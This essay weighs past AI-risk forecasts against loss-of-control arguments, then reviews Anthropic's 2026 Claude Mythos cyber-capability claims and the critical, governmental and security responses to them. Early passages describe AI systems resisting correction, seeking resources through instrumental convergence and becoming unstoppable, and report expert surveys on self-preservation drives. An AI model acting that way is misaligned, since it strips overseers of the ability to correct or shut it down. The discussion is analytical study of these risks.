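Most of the failed predictions were about misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm. The most serious present warnings are about losing control of AI itself. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat these as separate categories because the second kind of harm can happen even if everybody involved means well. The usual case for it goes roughly like this:

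1. Developers train AI systems instead of programming their goals line by line, so a system may end up pursuing something its developers did not intend.
2. Whatever a system's goal is, it will usually be easier to achieve if the system keeps running and gains resources. Researchers call this tendency "instrumental convergence".
3. A capable enough system might therefore resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it.

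The argument's three steps don't depend on how many spammers can afford a language model or whether voters believe a fake recording, so someone could be completely wrong about GPT-2 and still be right about all three.

AI experts disagree about the steps in the argument for existential risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. About half agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, and 35 percent agreed that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, and the experts least familiar with such ideas were the least worried.

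Field suggests that explaining the ideas better would help, but people may read about them because they already worry. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

A critic can still make a good case that misses in one kind of warning cast doubt on the other. Some of the same people, including Amodei, gave both kinds, and they may have reasoned the same way each time. They may have seen a capability growing fast, projected it forward, and paid too little attention to the obstacles between a capability and a disaster. The writer Casey Mock, whom Marcus quotes with approval, calls the predictions of "doomers" wrong "nearly without exception", which is false of Kokotajlo's technical forecasts. Mock blames their habit of treating politics and culture as stable and predictable, and of expecting powerful people to respond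 sensibly to careful arguments. His diagnosis is close to the one Nardo reached from the other side of the debate.

The critic can add that near-term predictions are the only track record available, since nobody can build up a record of predicting human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point about human-level AI, which will arrive only once, so forecasters can't learn from repeated results how accurate they are. The paper recommends tracking how different groups do on near-term questions and giving more weight to those who do well. If that is sensible, when people keep overestimating near-term harm, their predictions of a larger harm should get somewhat less weight.

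One argument against transfer is that participants' near-term accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to their long-term views. Another is that the warners were wrong mostly about the four obstacles between capability and harm, and three of these matter much less for loss of control. Cost is no obstacle, because a company has already paid to build the system. Ease of use hardly matters if the system acts by itself. No human has to want destruction either, because by step 2 the system could have its own reasons to resist people.

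A poor record does seem relevant to predictions about defences. The third step of the argument assumes that people will fail to stop the system, and the failed warnings about misuse often assumed that defences would fail too. Someone who underestimated how well platforms, laboratories and ordinary readers would cope in 2024 may also be underestimating how well people would cope with a system that resists them. But those defences worked against human opponents who were often clumsy, so their success is limited evidence about an opponent that plans better than people do.

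Marcus attacks the same step without relying on anyone's record, so his objection would be just as strong if OpenAI had been right about GPT-2. In September 2026 he granted, for the sake of argument, that machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged. He asked how this would kill every human being, and said he had never seen anyone who predicts extinction answer that with "nuance and sophistication". His objection is also easier to answer than a complaint about past failures, because people who predict extinction can try to supply the explanation.

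A reader who fully accepts the critics' case still has to decide how much to discount the experts' estimates. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. If that were five times too high, like the forecasts for novices in Active Site's trial, the chance would be 2 percent. Nobody has shown that this factor applies to him, and the right one could be much larger or smaller. But a 2 percent chance that everyone dies within ten years would still deserve a great deal of weight.

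## A test on a later warning: Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a powerful new AI model, and said it would not release it to the public. Many people immediately thought of GPT-2. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, had put their names to OpenAI's 2019 post announcing GPT-2. By December there was enough outside evidence to judge how far the comparison holds.

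### What Anthropic claimed

The worry about Claude Mythos Preview was its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, the mistakes in software that let an attacker break in, steal data or shut a system down. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this. In a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, with hardly any human guidance.

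Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to reach this level before long, and wrote that the fallout "could be severe". It gave no date or probability for an attack. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards, which it would first test on a weaker model.

In the meantime, eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use Mythos to repair their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important programs could do the same. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

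As evidence, Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint it could later use to prove what it had known in April.

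Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's used the words "too dangerous to release", but the phrase is fairer shorthand for Anthropic's position. In May, Anthropic wrote that it had not released such a model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

### The critics' case

A day after the announcement, Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made one widely reported test easier by switching off a normal protection, that small, free models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," but accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation.

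In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport agreed that little about Mythos was new. He recalled that security researchers had worried about this use of language models since the first ones reached consumers, and that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities. On a well-known security test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent and Mythos 83.1 percent, which he called solid incremental progress.

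Other critics complained that outsiders could not check the numbers. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, from flyingpenguin, objected that Anthropic's 244-page technical document gave no count of the flaws and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch*, the claim of "thousands" relied on just 198 manual reviews. A random sample of 198 is enough to estimate an error rate to within about seven percentage points, so how Anthropic picked the sample matters more than its size.

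Marcus made the comparison with GPT-2 in June, when Anthropic released a version of the model to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed to the names on the 2019 post and accused those people of "running literally the same play for seven years: scare, hype", and eventually release. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement and that "the world has not ended".

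The usual reply was that Anthropic's warning could be checked, because the company was reporting specific flaws to the people who maintained the software. OpenAI's 2019 warning had been about imagined misuses of a text generator. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* drew this contrast within days of the announcement. It also quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, "but in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

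### What outsiders found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute called this a step up but warned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected one.

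The most useful review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates two skills that most of the argument had run together:

- Exploiting a known flaw: Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. This was a big jump.
- Finding new flaws: the evidence is unclear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations rose to about 3.6 times its 2025 level in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on looking for them.

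Newport was therefore partly right about finding flaws and wrong about exploiting them. Scores on the test he cited had little room left to rise, because some of its questions are faulty, so even a perfect model could not score 100 percent. Mythos also failed about half as often, since its score rose from 66.6 to 83.1 percent. On a harder test with the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic ran that test with the protection off, as Marcus said, but it was off for both models and so can't explain the difference.

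The evidence about small models was also weaker than it looked. Newport cited two reports that cheap models had found the same flaws, but a reader pointed out in a comment on his article that both described a single experiment by the security company AISLE. The researchers had shown the small models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, which made the flaws much easier to find.

The best evidence for the critics came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos then found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

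Anthropic answered the complaint about false positives on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos had by then reported 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those:

- 1,587 were real (90.6 percent), so the false-positive rate was 9.4 percent.
- 1,094 were both real and as serious as Mythos had said (62.4 percent).

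The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer objected that the larger totals were still the model's own ungraded output, and that people had checked only 28 percent of the findings labeled serious. That is true, but "thousands" would still be accurate if only half of the 6,202 were serious, since that would leave about 3,100.

Repairs went much more slowly. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had a fix. Anthropic said that maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up, and that some had asked it to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of fixes suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He was right to complain that Anthropic withheld the details, but without them he could not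 be so sure that Mythos was no better.

The results had improved little by late summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security-flaw data company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. Only 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached it. Developers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. It is a bad sign that withdrawals outnumbered fixes, but these counts don't give a false-positive rate, because about 2,100 reports were still waiting for a fix and withdrawing a report takes less work than repairing software. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Anthropic also claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, more than twice as many as its ledger listed.

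So Anthropic exaggerated how serious the flaws were and kept poor records of them. It did not invent them.

### Nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities as the company's restricted models. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Fable blocks risky requests about security and biology and passes most of them to a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer limits, only to vetted partners.

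Marcus described the sequence of events accurately, but those events are weak evidence about Anthropic's motive. A company that honestly held a model back until it had safeguards would also give a warning, attract attention and then release the model, and Anthropic had said in April that it meant to do this.

The timing is better evidence for him. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and 18 days later it said it had them. In between, it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in those weeks, and at the launch it reported that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But readers had to take much of that on trust from a company with a lot to gain.

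### Washington changes its mind

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department banned all foreign nationals from using the two new models. Officials feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

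This was a change for an administration that had mocked such fears. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks had complained of a "doomer industrial complex" and declared in 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". On his first day back in office, President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's order requiring companies to share safety tests with the government.

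In the spring of 2026, after officials saw what Mythos could do, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120 and began to discuss government reviews of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give officials early access to their new models. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the policy changes are public record.

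The ban lasted less than three weeks. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates the return of Fable 5 to 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating attempts to break safeguards. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days early. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

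The government's reaction is some evidence that the warning was sound, because these officials had strong reasons to dismiss it as hype. They had ridiculed AI safety in public, and the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic. They also had information from outside Anthropic, since the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. But governments can overreact, and although the ban shows what officials feared, it doesn't show what would have happened without it.

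### The PHP flaws and the November outages

The biggest discovery of the year came from other companies' models. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* names the OpenAI model. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranked the finding among the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that AI found the problem before attackers did.

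Both sides can cite this episode. Anthropic had said in April that such abilities would soon spread, and six and a half months later they had. Critics had said that finding serious flaws didn't require Mythos, and in this case it didn't. The episode also suggests that holding back one company's model could delay the spread only briefly, as with GPT-2.

No disaster followed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days of the fixes' release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

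Over six days in November, Microsoft's email and office software failed for almost a day, air traffic controllers grounded flights across the United States, customers at two large banks couldn't reach their money, and the NSA lost its classified internal network. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth blamed pressure to fix AI-found flaws so fast that the fixes break other things. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had given Congress much the same explanation.

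The public explanations only partly fit the warning. In *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Microsoft traced its failure to a July update, while the government attributed the grounded flights to a contractor replacing copper wiring. No company or agency called any of the failures an attack. The number of published flaws had more than doubled since 2025, but the number that needed urgent repair had not grown much.

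Marcus had told people in April not to panic, but he was now alarmed. In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, Marcus (2026) held AI partly responsible, blaming careless AI-written code and uncontrolled agents as well as criminals. That doesn't contradict his view that Anthropic oversold one model. But he also called his earlier prediction of the largest cyberattack in history "largely correct", while admitting he had the year wrong. His evidence was the outages and a reported attack on the websites of 178 organisations, which is serious but hardly enough to establish a record.

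### How good a precedent was GPT-2?

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence offered | Samples of text and a list of imagined misuses | Repaired flaws at once, error rates after six weeks, a public ledger |
| Kind of harm | Fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam | Attacks on the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids |
| Who could check | A few partner institutions; most researchers waited for the full model | Software maintainers, partner companies and the British government, though most findings stayed secret |
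| Commercial interest | Publicity, before OpenAI sold access to any model | A company worth $965 billion in May that was preparing to sell shares |
| Time held back | Nine months | Nine weeks for a version with safeguards; the less restricted version was still limited in October |

In April, the GPT-2 story was a good guide to what Anthropic would do next. The company released the model's abilities to the public, rivals caught up, and the publicity went further than the evidence. No catastrophe came in the first months. The commercial motive that critics suspected in 2019 was much stronger in 2026.

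The GPT-2 story was a poor guide to Mythos's abilities, because Mythos could already do what Anthropic described, at least against weakly defended systems, while GPT-2 could not do most of what OpenAI feared.

It also misses that propaganda has to find readers who believe it, while an attack on software doesn't need to persuade anyone. Plenty of people already want to carry out such attacks, since cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year by Anthropic's rough estimate. The main obstacle is therefore defences, which are slow. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that companies took a median of 43 days to repair critical flaws in 2025, while one attacker needed nine hours to turn a newly announced flaw into an attack. By November, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, found that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics both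 expected such disruption to become a normal part of life.

Anthropic was right that Mythos was unusually good at exploiting flaws and that others would soon have similar tools. Its warning of severe fallout is untested, because it concerned models without safeguards and gave no date. Anthropic can't yet say the harm was averted. Attackers can't use a flaw that developers have repaired, but nobody knows which of the repaired flaws they would have found, and most of the flaws Mythos reported were still unrepaired when Garrity counted them.
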